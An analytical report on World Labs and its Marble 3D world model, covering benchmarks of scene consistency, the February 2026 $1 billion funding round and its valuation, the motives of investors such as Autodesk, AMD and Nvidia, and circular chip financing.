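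Even separating the objects is difficult. *WorldAct* (2026) presents a method that splits a Marble world into individual objects and regenerates each one. Twenty people rated the results for six Marble scenes on a five-point scale. The original scenes scored 4.20 for naturalness, but objects taken from them scored only 2.58 for the completeness of their surfaces, compared with 3.93 after regeneration. Six scenes is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own method. Still, the low score makes sense, because an object's hidden surfaces hardly matter until someone moves the object.

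Marble could add smoke, flames and flowing water to an exported video, but the 3D world itself stayed still. In its Marble announcement, World Labs called interactivity a key opportunity for future models, and its RTFM post listed moving worlds and interaction as features still to add.

### How researchers measure consistency

Measuring consistency is harder than it sounds. If a model barely moves the camera, the view at the end will closely match the view at the start, and the model will seem to have an excellent memory. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this by comparing pairs of frames from the same video. One pair shows a place before and after the camera has left it. A baseline pair is about as far apart in time but does not show a return, and a third pair consists of frames only moments apart. The score is:

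score = (similarity on return − baseline similarity) ÷ (similarity of close frames − baseline similarity)

If the similarities are 0.7 on return, 0.5 for the baseline and 0.9 for close frames, the score is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the frames are no more alike than usual when the view returns to a place, and 1 means they match as well as frames moments apart.

Gu and colleagues tested seven video models on 100 starting scenes with three camera routes each. The best model scored 0.706 and the worst 0.016. WonderWorld, which stores an explicit 3D scene, scored 1.510. Scores can exceed 1 because a stored scene looks almost identical when the camera returns to it, while even close frames differ a little as the camera moves. The researchers included WonderWorld as an example of near-perfect memory, not as a competitor, and the best video model came from their own team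 at Alibaba. Still, the large gap supports World Labs' original argument for storing scenes in 3D.

The same test gives some support to RTFM's approach. The top four video models all look up earlier frames or views by location, much as RTFM does, while two that just feed in recent frames scored 0.100 and 0.141. The models also differ in size and training, so the lookup may not fully explain the difference in scores.

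Returning to a place from a new direction is harder, because the model can't copy an earlier frame. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 60 tasks, half ending at a view the model had already shown and half at a new view of the same place. Google's Gemini scored the geometry from 0 to 1. Genie 3 did best, but its score fell from 0.820 on familiar views to 0.520 on new ones. It scored only 0.300 when the camera moved forward and then looked back. Genie 3 is also a Google model, so using Gemini as the judge may have raised its scores, but that would not explain the drop.

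Neither benchmark included Marble or RTFM, and both came out months after the February round. *WorldScore* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from April 2025, is linked to World Labs through Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the paper. It tested 19 models on 3,000 examples. To measure 3D consistency, it estimates the depth of every pixel and checks whether points line up from one frame to the next. This catches a wall that suddenly bends, but it could easily miss a lamp that changes colour while the viewer is looking at the door, because it compares only consecutive frames and ignores changes in appearance.

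Most published comparisons that include Marble come from competitors. *HY-World 2.0* (2026), from Tencent, says its worlds keep more detail and have more consistent geometry than Marble's when seen from new positions. *WorldClaw* (2026), also from Tencent, compares several systems on a medieval village and reports that Marble's version was sharp near the starting point but had incomplete or distorted geometry farther away and individual blobs visible close up. *WorldGen* says Marble is poorly suited to large, interactive game worlds, and that its own scenes stay consistent over an area of about 50 by 50 metres. The complaint about distance is credible even though it comes from competitors, because World Labs itself said that parts of a world could break down into artifacts, and offered its expansion tool partly as a way to repair them.

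### Users and revenue

Investors outside the company had very little commercial information. World Labs' announcements of Marble and the World API gave no figures for users, subscribers or sales. In December 2025, Contrary Research counted nearly 3,000 test users in Marble's official Discord group and described the company as "pre-revenue". That description is doubtful because Contrary also called Marble a free test version, though paid plans had gone on sale a month earlier. Contrary was probably working from older information, but revenue was very likely still small.

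If all 3,000 people in the Discord group had paid for the $20-a-month plan, World Labs would have earned $720,000 a year. On the $95 plan, it would have earned about $3.4 million a year, or about a third of 1% of the $1 billion that investors were about to put in. These figures are only a rough guide, since many members surely paid nothing and some paying customers would not have joined the group.

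Sales to businesses could have been worth more. In December 2024 World Labs agreed to supply its technology to EON Reality, which makes virtual training for schools and companies. The API announcement lists several other users, including Escape.ai, which turns films into places that viewers can explore, and Fenestra, which makes software for architects. Lightwheel was working with World Labs on testing robots in many simulated environments. The announcement gives no figures for what any of them paid, and it describes Lightwheel as a research partner, so that work may have brought in no money.

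Competition was also increasing. On 29 January 2026, Google released Genie 3 to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, according to Starling Lab. Google was one of World Labs' strongest competitors, but World Labs had also chosen Google Cloud as its main supplier of computing power.

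## The February 2026 round: amount, valuation and backers other than chipmakers

World Labs announced the February round in a blog post of fewer than 100 words. The company wrote that it had raised $1 billion from the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, as well as Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity, Sea and others it did not name. It listed the six named investors alphabetically, so the order does not show who invested most. It did not identify a lead investor, give a valuation or say how much each investor contributed. According to Singh, World Labs did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters.

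The round brought World Labs' total funding to at least $1.23 billion, including $230 million from 2024, although Construction Dive reported the total as $1 billion. Cisco's undisclosed investment would make the total a little higher.

World Labs wrote that it wanted to build world models for storytelling, creativity, robotics and scientific discovery. SiliconANGLE found that it was advertising for an engineer to work on simultaneous localisation and mapping, which lets a robot map an unfamiliar place while tracking its own position, and for a specialist in 3D reconstruction, which robots use to turn sensor data into maps. Marble's users were still mostly in visual effects and games, according to DEVELOP3D's *Autodesk bets $200 million on World Labs’ AI*, so World Labs was raising money partly for a market it had only begun to enter.

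### The investors World Labs did not name

Some news reports added Andreessen Horowitz to the list. The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* cites the company's blog post, but the post does not mention the firm. Architosh's *Autodesk makes $200m investment in World Labs* (2026) also lists it, without giving a source. The claim is plausible, because existing backers nearly always invest in a start-up's next round, as SiliconANGLE had noted in January. But in April, AMD's lawyers on the round, Latham & Watkins (2026), repeated the six names and "among others".

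World Labs' website lists 20 backers but gives no dates, so it does not show which of them invested in the February round. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, had been a shareholder since 2024. The list also includes three state-owned investors: ADIC (presumably the Abu Dhabi Investment Council), Sanabil, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, and Singapore's Temasek. It is not known when these three first invested, but it was most likely in the February round.

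The circumstantial case is strongest for Temasek, which was investing in this field at about the same time. It backed AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's world-model company, in a round that AMI announced on 10 March 2026, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. State funds can also invest very large sums, and investors other than Autodesk supplied $800 million of World Labs' round. At least one of the three probably joined in February, but there is no firm evidence that any of them did. Such funds mainly seek returns and can wait longer for them than venture funds can, though their governments may also hope to attract AI companies.

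### The reported $5 billion valuation

The best-known valuation figure, $5 billion, comes from leaked talks about a smaller round, reported before the announcement. On 22 January 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that World Labs was in talks to raise up to $500 million at that valuation. According to SiliconANGLE, the sources added that the terms could still change. World Labs ultimately raised $1 billion.

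It is also unclear whether the $5 billion valuation included the new money. Bloomberg sometimes specifies this. Its *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) gives the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence a valuation of more than $11 billion "including dollars raised", a post-money figure. The summaries of the World Labs story by Reuters, SiliconANGLE and The Decoder contain no such phrase.

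If $5 billion was the post-money valuation of the final round, investors got 20% of the company for their $1 billion. If it was the pre-money valuation, the company was worth $6 billion afterwards and they got 16.7%. A third possibility is that the January talks were about raising $500 million at a post-money valuation of $5 billion, which would have valued the existing company at $4.5 billion. If World Labs then doubled the round by selling twice as many new shares at the same price, its post-money valuation rose to $5.5 billion.

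| What the $5 billion meant | Pre-money | Post-money | Stake for $1 billion | Autodesk's stake for $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money, for the final round | $4 billion | $5 billion | 20% | 4% |
| Post-money, for a $500 million round | $4.5 billion | $5.5 billion | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| Pre-money | $5 billion | $6 billion | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The choice makes little difference to earlier shareholders. Someone who owned 10% of World Labs before the round and bought nothing in it would own between 8% and 8.3% afterwards. It matters more whether the January price still applied. If the round doubled in size because many investors wanted to get in, World Labs could have raised the price as well.

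The February valuation was probably not far above $8.2 billion, the price AMD agreed to pay for the company in September (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). If it had been, the newest investors would have accepted a lower price after only seven months, which can happen, but usually to companies in trouble.

The data site TipRanks lists $5 billion as the post-money valuation, but it most likely took the figure from news reports and put it in the post-money column. It cites no source, dates the round to 5 June 2026 and shows it as World Labs' only round. It also calls the round a "Series B", the name AMD gave to a 2024 round.

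Any of these valuations would be high for a two-year-old company. The median US start-up raising a Series C in the first half of 2026 had a pre-money valuation of $546 million, according to the August 2026 issue of *Venture Capital & Growth Equity Insights*, a newsletter from the law firm Cravath. The median for Series D and later rounds was about $2 billion. World Labs' pre-money valuation of $4 billion to $5 billion was seven to nine times the Series C median and at least twice the median for later rounds. Both medians were at record levels, mainly because of very large AI deals.

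### Fidelity, and the search for a share price

Fidelity's mutual fund reports are the most promising place to look for the February price, but two of the funds do not list World Labs. *Consolidated Quarterly Holdings Report* (2026) covers the Fidelity Growth Company K6 Fund as of 28 February 2026, ten days after the announcement, and is recent enough to include shares in a medical company that the fund bought on 18 February. Fidelity's *Portfolio Holdings Listing* (2026), dated 9 July, covers the much larger Contrafund.

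This leaves the $5 billion valuation unconfirmed, but it is no reason to doubt that Fidelity invested. Fidelity Management & Research runs many other funds, and any of them could hold the shares.

The K6 fund's entry for Physical Intelligence shows what a World Labs entry could have revealed. The fund valued its 12,400 Series B shares at $3,366,476, or about $271.49 each. Bloomberg reported that the company's last round valued it at $5.6 billion. If the fund used that round's price, Physical Intelligence had roughly 20.6 million shares ($5.6 billion ÷ $271.49). The reverse calculation would give World Labs' valuation, but it requires a share price and a share count, and neither is public.

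Fidelity might want World Labs shares because small stakes in AI companies can grow quickly, as the two funds' reports show. In July, Contrafund held about $488 million of Anthropic, $408 million of OpenAI, $110 million of Databricks and $8 million of Physical Intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI together made up only half a percent of the roughly $180 billion fund. The K6 fund paid $2.8 million for Anthropic's Series F shares in August 2025 and valued them at $5.1 million by the end of February, a gain of 84% in about six months.

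A stake in World Labs would fit Fidelity's habit of buying small stakes in many private AI companies. Fidelity's own reason for investing is harder to find, since Reuters, SiliconANGLE and PYMNTS quoted nobody from the firm in their reports on the round. Fidelity also had an indirect interest in some of its fellow investors, since its Contrafund owned $16.6 billion of shares in Nvidia, $282 million in AMD and $164 million in Sea.

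### Autodesk's $200 million

Autodesk explained its investment in much more detail. It sells AutoCAD and Revit to building designers, and Maya and 3ds Max to animators and visual effects artists. Andy Lopez, a spokesman, told Construction Dive that the $200 million was Autodesk's largest ever investment in a start-up.

Metrology News' *Autodesk Invests $200 Million in World Labs to Advance Physical-World AI* calls Autodesk the largest participant in the round. Neither company's announcement makes that claim, but it could easily be true. The five other named investors put in an average of $160 million each if they supplied all of the remaining $800 million, and less if unnamed investors also contributed. But investors rarely split a round equally, so another investor could have put in more than $200 million.

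Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, argued in a post that language models are not enough for the company's customers, because someone designing a bridge or a complicated machine part needs AI that can reason about structure, materials and physics in three dimensions. He also contrasted the investment with the money going into ever-larger models and huge data centres, calling it a different path for AI. The contrast is a bit strained, since World Labs presumably needed $1 billion largely because training its models takes a lot of computing power, and two of its other investors sell the chips.

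Under the agreement, Autodesk advises World Labs and the two companies collaborate "at the research and model level". Daron Green, Autodesk's chief scientist, told TechCrunch that the partnership was in its early days and its exact form had not been decided. Either company might use the other's models. An architect could generate a rough office interior with Marble and then design the desks precisely in Autodesk's software.

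The agreement does not include data sharing. 3D training data is scarce, and Autodesk's customers have spent decades making detailed models of buildings, machines and film sets. Those files would probably have been the most useful thing Autodesk could offer World Labs, apart from money. But many are confidential, and customers would have been angry to learn that a start-up was training on them. Autodesk can still offer its knowledge of geometry, simulation and how designers work.

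The companies planned to start with media and entertainment rather than with projects like Anagnost's bridges. That is sensible, because a film set only has to look right on camera, while a builder needs exact dimensions and an engineer needs to know how much weight a beam can carry. In Pyae's study, Marble couldn't reliably produce even the number of tables a user asked for. AEC Magazine's *Autodesk’s $200m bet on spatial AI* argues that architects and engineers should care less about the size of the investment than about what World Labs builds. In February 2026, what it had built was mostly a way to picture a place early in a project, before anyone had worked out how to construct it.

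### Was Autodesk protecting its own software?

According to *Autodesk Bets $200M on Fei-Fei Li’s Spatial AI Startup* (2026), the deal also appears designed to give Autodesk access to the technology before its competitors. Autodesk's announcement does not mention this motive.

Marble is a real threat to Autodesk because it automates some of the work for which studios buy Maya and 3ds Max, where artists build 3D objects and scenes largely by hand. Contrary Research puts the cost of a major game at over $300 million and says 30–40% of studio budgets go to labour-intensive 3D modelling and design, which is $90 million to $120 million for a $300 million game. If studios could generate much of this material, they would need fewer modellers and might buy fewer Autodesk subscriptions. The partnership started in entertainment, where Marble was already closest to replacing paid work, which is consistent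 with Autodesk defending itself against this threat.

But the deal gives Autodesk little protection from competitors. Autodesk did not announce any exclusive rights, and Adobe, which also sells 3D design tools, had invested in World Labs in 2024. The World API, which opened in January, let other software companies build Marble into their own products, and users could already take Marble's worlds into Blender and Houdini, two rivals of Autodesk's Maya. A shareholder with 3% or 4% can't normally stop competitors from investing in World Labs or using Marble.

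The stake is also too small to work as financial insurance. If World Labs grew to be worth $50 billion, a 4% stake would be worth $2 billion before any dilution. Autodesk's annual revenue is more than $6 billion, so the gain would make up for about four months of lost sales.

Autodesk did get a close view of World Labs' research. As an adviser working with the models, it may learn a year or two before the market does which kinds of modelling work they can replace, and it could use that time to change its products. The defensive motive is therefore believable, but it explains the advisory role better than the size of the investment. Autodesk could probably have become an adviser for much less than $200 million, so it presumably also expected the shares to rise.

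### Andreessen Horowitz, Emerson Collective and Sea

The February reports from Reuters, SiliconANGLE and PYMNTS do not quote any of these three investors, so any explanation of why they invested in this round is partly guesswork.

Andreessen Horowitz published its case for World Labs in 2024. If it did invest again in February, it may have wanted to avoid dilution. An investor that owned 10% of the company would have had to buy 10% of the new shares, for $100 million, to keep its 10% stake. The firm also led early rounds in the language-model company Mistral, the image-model company Black Forest Labs and Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded. World Labs gave it a position in 3D. In July 2026, after the round, the firm's Casado interviewed Li about World Labs' purchase of SceniX and the use of simulation in robotics, according to World Labs' list of recent items (2026).

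Emerson Collective's reasons for investing are harder to infer. It is a limited liability company, so it can make ordinary investments as well as grants, and unlike a mutual fund, it doesn't have to publish its holdings. It had earlier backed former Apple designer Jony Ive's device start-up, io, which OpenAI bought in 2025. Emerson may have invested in World Labs because its social aims fit Li's long-held view that AI should serve people and add to their abilities, or simply because it expected to make money.

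Sea could be either a financial or a strategic investor. Its games company, Garena, could use generated scenes, and its shopping site, Shopee, could let customers see furniture in a 3D room. But Sea, unlike Autodesk, announced no partnership with World Labs, and it also invested in AMI Labs, whose round became public 20 days after World Labs'. Its investments look more like a bet on world models in general than a search for one supplier.

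### How the round compares with its rivals'

AMI Labs is the closest comparison. According to Sacra, it raised $1.03 billion at a post-money valuation of about $4.5 billion, which implies a pre-money valuation of about $3.5 billion and a stake of about 23% for the round's investors. This was AMI's first disclosed round, and Sacra classes it as a seed round, the stage at which most start-ups raise a few million dollars.

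If the $5 billion figure for World Labs is right, its pre-money valuation was between $500 million and $1.5 billion higher than AMI's. That seems a fairly modest premium for a company that had been working for about two years and had a product on sale, which suggests that investors in both companies were mostly paying for the founders and the idea.

However, the AMI price is weak evidence that the World Labs price was reasonable, because many of the same investors set both prices within a month. Nvidia and Sea bought shares in both rounds, and Temasek and Samsung backed both companies. Eric Schmidt, who had invested in World Labs in 2024, also backed AMI.

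Runway, which began with video generation, raised $315 million a few days before World Labs' announcement, and Nvidia and AMD invested in both rounds. According to SiliconANGLE, robotics companies can use Runway's newest model, GWM-1, to test their software in simulations. Runway was therefore pursuing the same customers as World Labs, with about a third as much new money.

Investors were paying even more for robotics. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence, which builds AI models to control robots, was discussing raising about $1 billion at a post-money valuation of more than $11 billion, roughly double its valuation four months earlier. Its new investors would get at most about 9% of the company, while the same amount bought 17–20% of World Labs. Investors' interest in robotics may help explain why World Labs was hiring robotics engineers.

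World Labs was also not unusual in taking so much money from companies with products to sell. Deals that included a corporate venture investor made up 68% of the value of AI and machine-learning deals in 2025, according to the February issue of Cravath's newsletter.

### Paying $5 billion for very little revenue

A $5 billion valuation would be high for a company that sold as little as World Labs. Even if Marble subscriptions brought in $3.4 million a year, which is a generous guess, the valuation would be more than 1,400 times annual sales. The true multiple was probably higher, unless business customers were paying a lot.

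If justifying the price meant tripling the February investors' money in five years, a return of about 25% a year, World Labs would have to be worth $15 billion by then, or more if it issued new shares along the way. If buyers then paid ten times annual sales, the company would need sales of $1.5 billion a year, equivalent to about 1.3 million people on the $95-a-month plan.

Games alone are unlikely to bring World Labs $1.5 billion a year. On Contrary's figures, a major game with a $300 million budget might need $90 million to $120 million of 3D modelling and design. If World Labs' software halved that cost and the company could charge a tenth of the saving, it would earn $4.5 million to $6 million per game. It would then need between 250 and 330 such games a year, and studios release far fewer. Smaller games, films and architecture would add revenue. Contrary expects demand for 3D generation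 to grow by 24% a year from 2025 to 2032, or about 4.5 times in total, but Contrary is part of a venture firm and its forecast may be optimistic.

Li argues that the market is much bigger than entertainment. According to PYMNTS's *World Labs Raises $1 Billion to Scale Spatial AI*, she said on 4 February that as AI systems move from analysing things to doing them, their main weakness is more in understanding and acting in physical places than in reasoning about text. If so, whoever builds the best model of physical space could sell it to makers of every kind of robot, and investors could learn very little about the company's future from Marble's subscriptions. Contrary says a single set of synthetic training data for robots can cost over $100,000, so some customers are already paying for something similar. World Labs would still have to sell the equivalent of 15,000 such datasets a year to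 reach $1.5 billion.

Investors also don't need Li to be right most of the time. Suppose there are only two outcomes. Either World Labs becomes worth $100 billion, and investors who bought at $5 billion make 20 times their money, or it disappoints and they get half their money back. Ignoring dilution, they break even on average if the chance of success, p, satisfies:

20p + 0.5(1 − p) = 1

This gives p = 0.5 ÷ 19.5, or about 2.6%. To triple their money on average, they would need a chance of about 13%. Someone who thinks world models will matter as much as language models might find 13% easy to believe, but someone who expects Google to win the market, or robot makers to train their own models, could reasonably put the chance below 2%.

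The February investors probably held preferred shares, so their chance of getting half their money back is better than it looks. If those shares carried the usual 1X preference and ranked equally with the earlier ones, World Labs would have owed its investors about $1.23 billion in a sale, plus whatever Cisco had paid. A $1.5 billion offer, 70% below the reported valuation, would probably have covered all of it. World Labs has not published the terms, and the protection would be worth less if the company borrowed heavily or no buyer offered that much. But just after the round, it had up to $1 billion in new cash and a research team that larger companies would have liked to hire.

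## Nvidia and AMD as investors

Nvidia and AMD, which compete to sell the chips that train and run AI models, both bought shares in World Labs in 2024 and again in February 2026. Neither company announced how much it invested, and AMD's lawyers on the February round, Latham & Watkins, give no figure either. Autodesk invested $200 million of the $1 billion. At a post-money valuation of $5 billion, the other $800 million would have bought 16% of World Labs. Nvidia and AMD shared that 16% with the remaining investors, so each probably got a few percent from the round.

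In early 2025, Nvidia had an estimated 92% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, according to Contrary Research. Nvidia wanted the whole market to grow, while AMD wanted AI developers to use its chips instead of Nvidia's.

### AMD's reasons

In a post on X about the round, AMD praised World Labs' "spatially cohesive 3D worlds", though some accounts of the post have "consistent" instead of "cohesive". World Labs also used "spatially cohesive" to describe Marble's output in its funding announcement, so the post shows little about AMD's own thinking.

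AMD Ventures explained its investment more fully in a post on 19 March 2026. AMD argued that the hard part of AI is now understanding space, rather than generating words and images. It expected world models to speed up creative work first and later provide simulations in which robots could learn. AMD also praised Fei-Fei Li's team and said it was "doubling down" on its earlier investment.

In its post, AMD said World Labs would expand its computing on Instinct GPUs, AMD's data-centre chips for AI. The two companies would adapt World Labs' models to the chips and work with cloud providers to sell the results. AMD therefore expected its investment to come with more use of its products, though it did not say how many chips World Labs would use or whether World Labs had promised to use any.

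AMD needs this kind of help because much AI software runs only on Nvidia's chips. Developers usually write the most demanding parts of a program in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. To run such a program on an AMD chip, they have to rewrite those parts, and the new version may be slow until engineers tune it.

AMD's work on Matrix3D, a research system that generates 3D worlds, shows what this involves. AMD engineers replaced drawing code written for CUDA with code in Triton, a language that works on several makers' chips, and sped up other steps. These software changes roughly halved the time to generate one world, from 2,887 seconds to 1,306 on an MI250 chip and from 972 seconds to 482 on the newer MI300. If AMD has to do this for every important model, it benefits from having a close relationship with the companies that build them and from starting before their software depends too heavily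 on CUDA.

### World Labs on AMD chips

The technical partnership began in 2025, some months after AMD became a shareholder. According to World Labs, it started with making models train and run more efficiently on AMD GPUs.

Li described the results on 5 January 2026, when she joined AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, on stage at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas. In the transcript, Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), Li says her staff photographed AMD's Silicon Valley office with ordinary phones. Marble turned the pictures into a 3D copy of the office, then redecorated it in several styles, including an Egyptian one.

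Li said World Labs got its real-time frame model, presumably RTFM or a later version, running on an AMD chip in under a week. Over the next few weeks, the companies made it more than four times as fast. The transcript garbles the chip's name, but zhangxinyue's *AMD Unveils Faster AI Chip at CES Alongside Fei-Fei Li* (2026) identifies it as the MI325X.

Li apparently measured the fourfold gain against the model's own earlier performance on AMD hardware, and she gave no comparison with Nvidia. Programs often run badly when first moved to a new chip, so the gain is less impressive than it sounds. If the first AMD version ran at a quarter of the Nvidia version's speed, for example, a fourfold improvement would only have made the two equally fast. The week it took to get the model running is better evidence for AMD, because it suggests that switching was not prohibitively difficult.

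Li also said that models of space need enormous memory and must run very fast. A video model has to respond each time the viewer moves, and RTFM keeps earlier frames for reference. The MI325X has 256 gigabytes of memory, more than three times that of the Nvidia H100, which World Labs had used for RTFM's public preview. Memory is therefore a plausible technical reason for choosing AMD, although Nvidia had newer chips with more memory than the H100.

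AMD and World Labs both benefited from the appearance, regardless of what the chips could do. AMD (2026) listed World Labs among the partners showing how they used its technology, alongside much better-known companies such as OpenAI and AstraZeneca. Li demonstrated Marble at one of the industry's largest events, about two weeks before news of the funding talks leaked.

AMD could hope that World Labs will come to use its chips as heavily as Luma AI, which makes video models. AMD and Amazon led a $90 million round for Luma in December 2024, according to Contrary. ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) reported that AMD chips were handling 60% of Luma's inference (running finished models) by CES, and that Luma planned to expand the partnership tenfold. By July 2026, thousands of MI325X chips were serving Luma's users, according to Luma (2026). World Labs has never said what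 share of its computing runs on AMD, but Li called the partnership "relatively new" in January, so World Labs was probably well behind Luma in its use of AMD chips.

### Nvidia as supplier, partner and rival

Nvidia does not appear to have publicly explained its investment in World Labs, so its motives have to be inferred from the two companies' considerable other work together.

Nvidia makes Isaac Sim, a program for testing robots in virtual environments. Building those environments by hand can take weeks, and Marble can produce them much faster. In December 2025 Nvidia published a tutorial on using Marble with Isaac Sim, with a kitchen from Marble's gallery as the example. The user downloads the kitchen twice, once as splats for its appearance and once as a simplified mesh of its solid surfaces. The user then converts the splats to Isaac Sim's format, lines them up with the floor, and doubles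 their size to match a real kitchen.

At this point the kitchen looks right, but a test cube passes through the furniture. The user then adds the mesh, makes it invisible and turns on collisions, so that a wheeled robot can drive around the kitchen and bump into the counters. According to Nvidia, the whole job takes hours.

In a World Labs case study, a simulated robot arm stacks bins in a warehouse that Marble generated. Someone had to add the arm, conveyor belt and boxes by hand, because the arm needed separate objects that it could move. Nvidia's software supplied the physics, and each company's product was more useful with the other's.

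This work also benefits Nvidia by keeping robot developers on its chips. The conversion tool in the tutorial requires an Nvidia GPU and CUDA. A robotics company that builds its testing around Marble and Isaac Sim would find it harder to move to AMD, even if World Labs used AMD chips to generate the kitchen.

A month after the round, NVIDIA (2026) named World Labs among the companies building on its technology and said World Labs was using Isaac Sim to check its world models. It also listed World Labs as a member of Inception, its programme for start-ups, which offers technical advice and access to computing. Membership alone means little, since Inception has over 40,000 members.

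In the same June 2026 announcement, Nvidia introduced its own world model, Cosmos 3, which it said can generate video, predict how a scene will change and produce actions for a robot. Developers can download the model and adapt it. Nvidia can afford to give Cosmos away because people who use it need chips, which Nvidia sells. World Labs had to charge for its models, so a good free alternative could limit its prices.

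In late 2025 Contrary judged World Labs and Nvidia largely complementary, but warned that they could become competitors if Nvidia moved further into generating 3D scenes. Nvidia was already doing so. At the end of its Marble tutorial, it suggests that readers also try Lyra, its research project that builds 3D scenes from images. *Lyra 2.0* (2026), apparently about the next version, is subtitled "Explorable Generative 3D Worlds", which would also describe Marble.

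When Nvidia launched Cosmos 3 in June, it formed a group of companies to develop open world models. The founding members included Runway and Black Forest Labs, but not World Labs. World Labs may have declined to join because it sold its own models, or Nvidia may not have asked. Nvidia was working with several of World Labs' competitors and did not depend on World Labs succeeding.

Nvidia could invest in World Labs without choosing between Cosmos, Marble and Runway's models, because it could sell chips to the users of all of them. Its stake would also gain value if Marble turned out better than Nvidia's own system. The relationship was riskier for World Labs, but refusing the money would not have stopped Nvidia from building Cosmos or Lyra.

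### Whose chips and cloud World Labs used

World Labs chose Google Cloud as its main computing supplier in October 2024. *Fei-Fei Li picks Google Cloud, where she led AI* (aiglobaltech, 2024) reports that World Labs planned to spend much of its funding on renting GPU servers for training, and estimates that the deal could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. World Labs had raised only $230 million by then, so a deal of that size would have required more funding or a lot of revenue.

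| Date | Chips or cloud | Known use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GPU servers on Google Cloud | Training models | aiglobaltech |
| 2025 | AMD GPUs | Work on training and inference | World Labs |
| October 2025 | Nvidia H100 | Public preview of RTFM | Rubloff |
| January 2026 | AMD MI325X | Running a real-time frame model | Rev, zhangxinyue |
| March 2026 | AMD Instinct GPUs, through cloud partners | Planned expansion | AMD |

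The Google servers very probably contained Nvidia chips, since Google Cloud mainly rented out Nvidia GPUs. If so, Nvidia supplied most of World Labs' computing in its first two years, and AMD was the newer supplier. But World Labs has not published how much it spent on either, and nothing indicates that it stopped using Nvidia chips when it began working with AMD.

With two suppliers, World Labs could move some work to AMD if Nvidia chips became scarce or expensive, and it might get a better price by threatening to move.

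### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends $60 million of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $20 million to make. The table compares this with selling the same chips to a customer that has its own money.

| | Customer funded by the chipmaker | Customer with its own money |
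|---|---|---|
| Spent on the customer's shares | $100 million | none |
| Received for chips | $60 million | $60 million |
| Spent making the chips | $20 million | $20 million |
| Change in the chipmaker's cash | −$60 million | +$40 million |
| Reported revenue | $60 million | $60 million |
| Profit on the chips | $40 million | $40 million |
| Shares owned, at cost | $100 million | none |

The chipmaker's revenue and profit on the chips are the same in both cases. The $100 million it invests does not count as an expense, because it receives shares that are supposed to be worth as much. But when it invests, it pays the customer more cash than it receives for the chips.

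This isn't necessarily a bad deal. If the start-up's shares triple, the chipmaker has $300 million of shares that cost it a net $60 million. If the start-up fails, the chipmaker writes off the $100 million and loses $60 million overall, after counting its earlier $40 million profit.

The arrangement can also make the chipmaker look more valuable. If stock market investors value it at 20 times its annual profit and assume the $40 million will recur every year, they will add $800 million to its market value (ignoring tax and other costs). But the start-up can only repeat the purchase if it finds customers or raises more money.

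Whether a chipmaker's investment increases its sales depends largely on what the start-up would have done without it. If the start-up had raised $900 million from other investors and $100 million from the chipmaker, it could easily have paid for $60 million of chips without the chipmaker's money, so the investment caused no extra sales. The concern that a chipmaker is funding its own sales is greater when it provides most of a customer's money, or when the contract requires the customer to spend the money on chips.

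### The criticism, and the answers to it

Critics say these deals make demand for AI chips look stronger than it is. Sales to customers that a supplier has funded look the same in its accounts as other sales, so other companies may build factories and data centres to meet demand that suppliers are partly funding.

The deals also increase a chipmaker's losses if spending on AI falls, because start-ups buy fewer chips and the chipmaker's shares in them lose value at the same time. Equipment makers such as Lucent took a similar risk in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when they lent customers the money to buy their equipment. When the boom ended, many of those customers could not repay the loans or order more equipment.

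Nvidia's largest deals are with OpenAI. In 2025 it proposed investing up to $100 billion in the company, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that figure was "never a commitment", according to Wu and Lichtenberg's *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (2026). Nvidia would still invest, possibly more than it ever had in one company, but not $100 billion, according to Ma's *Nvidia CEO denies ‘nonsense’ report he’s unhappy with OpenAI* (2026). It eventually provided $30 billion of a $110 billion round, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised $1B from A16Z, Nvidia*.

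Nvidia invested again in Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026, for an undisclosed amount. In the same deal, it agreed to supply chips that need at least 1 gigawatt of power, roughly what 750,000 homes use, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). AMD made a similar deal with Anthropic in July, committing to invest up to $5 billion in the company, which planned to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, according to The Energy Mag's *AMD, Anthropic Strike AI Chips Deal with up to 2 GW* (2026).

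Nvidia has answered the criticism by arguing that its investments are small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it invests in get most of their money elsewhere. That is a fair answer for most of the start-ups it backs, but it is less convincing for OpenAI, where Nvidia provided more than a quarter of the money in a very large round.

A stronger defence is that Nvidia has little trouble finding buyers. In January 2026 it was selling every AI chip it could make, according to zhangxinyue. If so, a chip sold to a company it had funded would otherwise have gone to another buyer, and the investment added nothing to revenue that quarter. The investment may still have helped keep prices high, though, and the defence holds only while chips are scarce. The defence is also weaker for AMD, which was still trying to win customers from Nvidia and had more reason to pay for them.

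### AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta

AMD gave its customers OpenAI and Meta warrants, which are rights to buy new AMD shares at a fixed price. In an ordinary investment, the chipmaker would instead buy shares in the customer.

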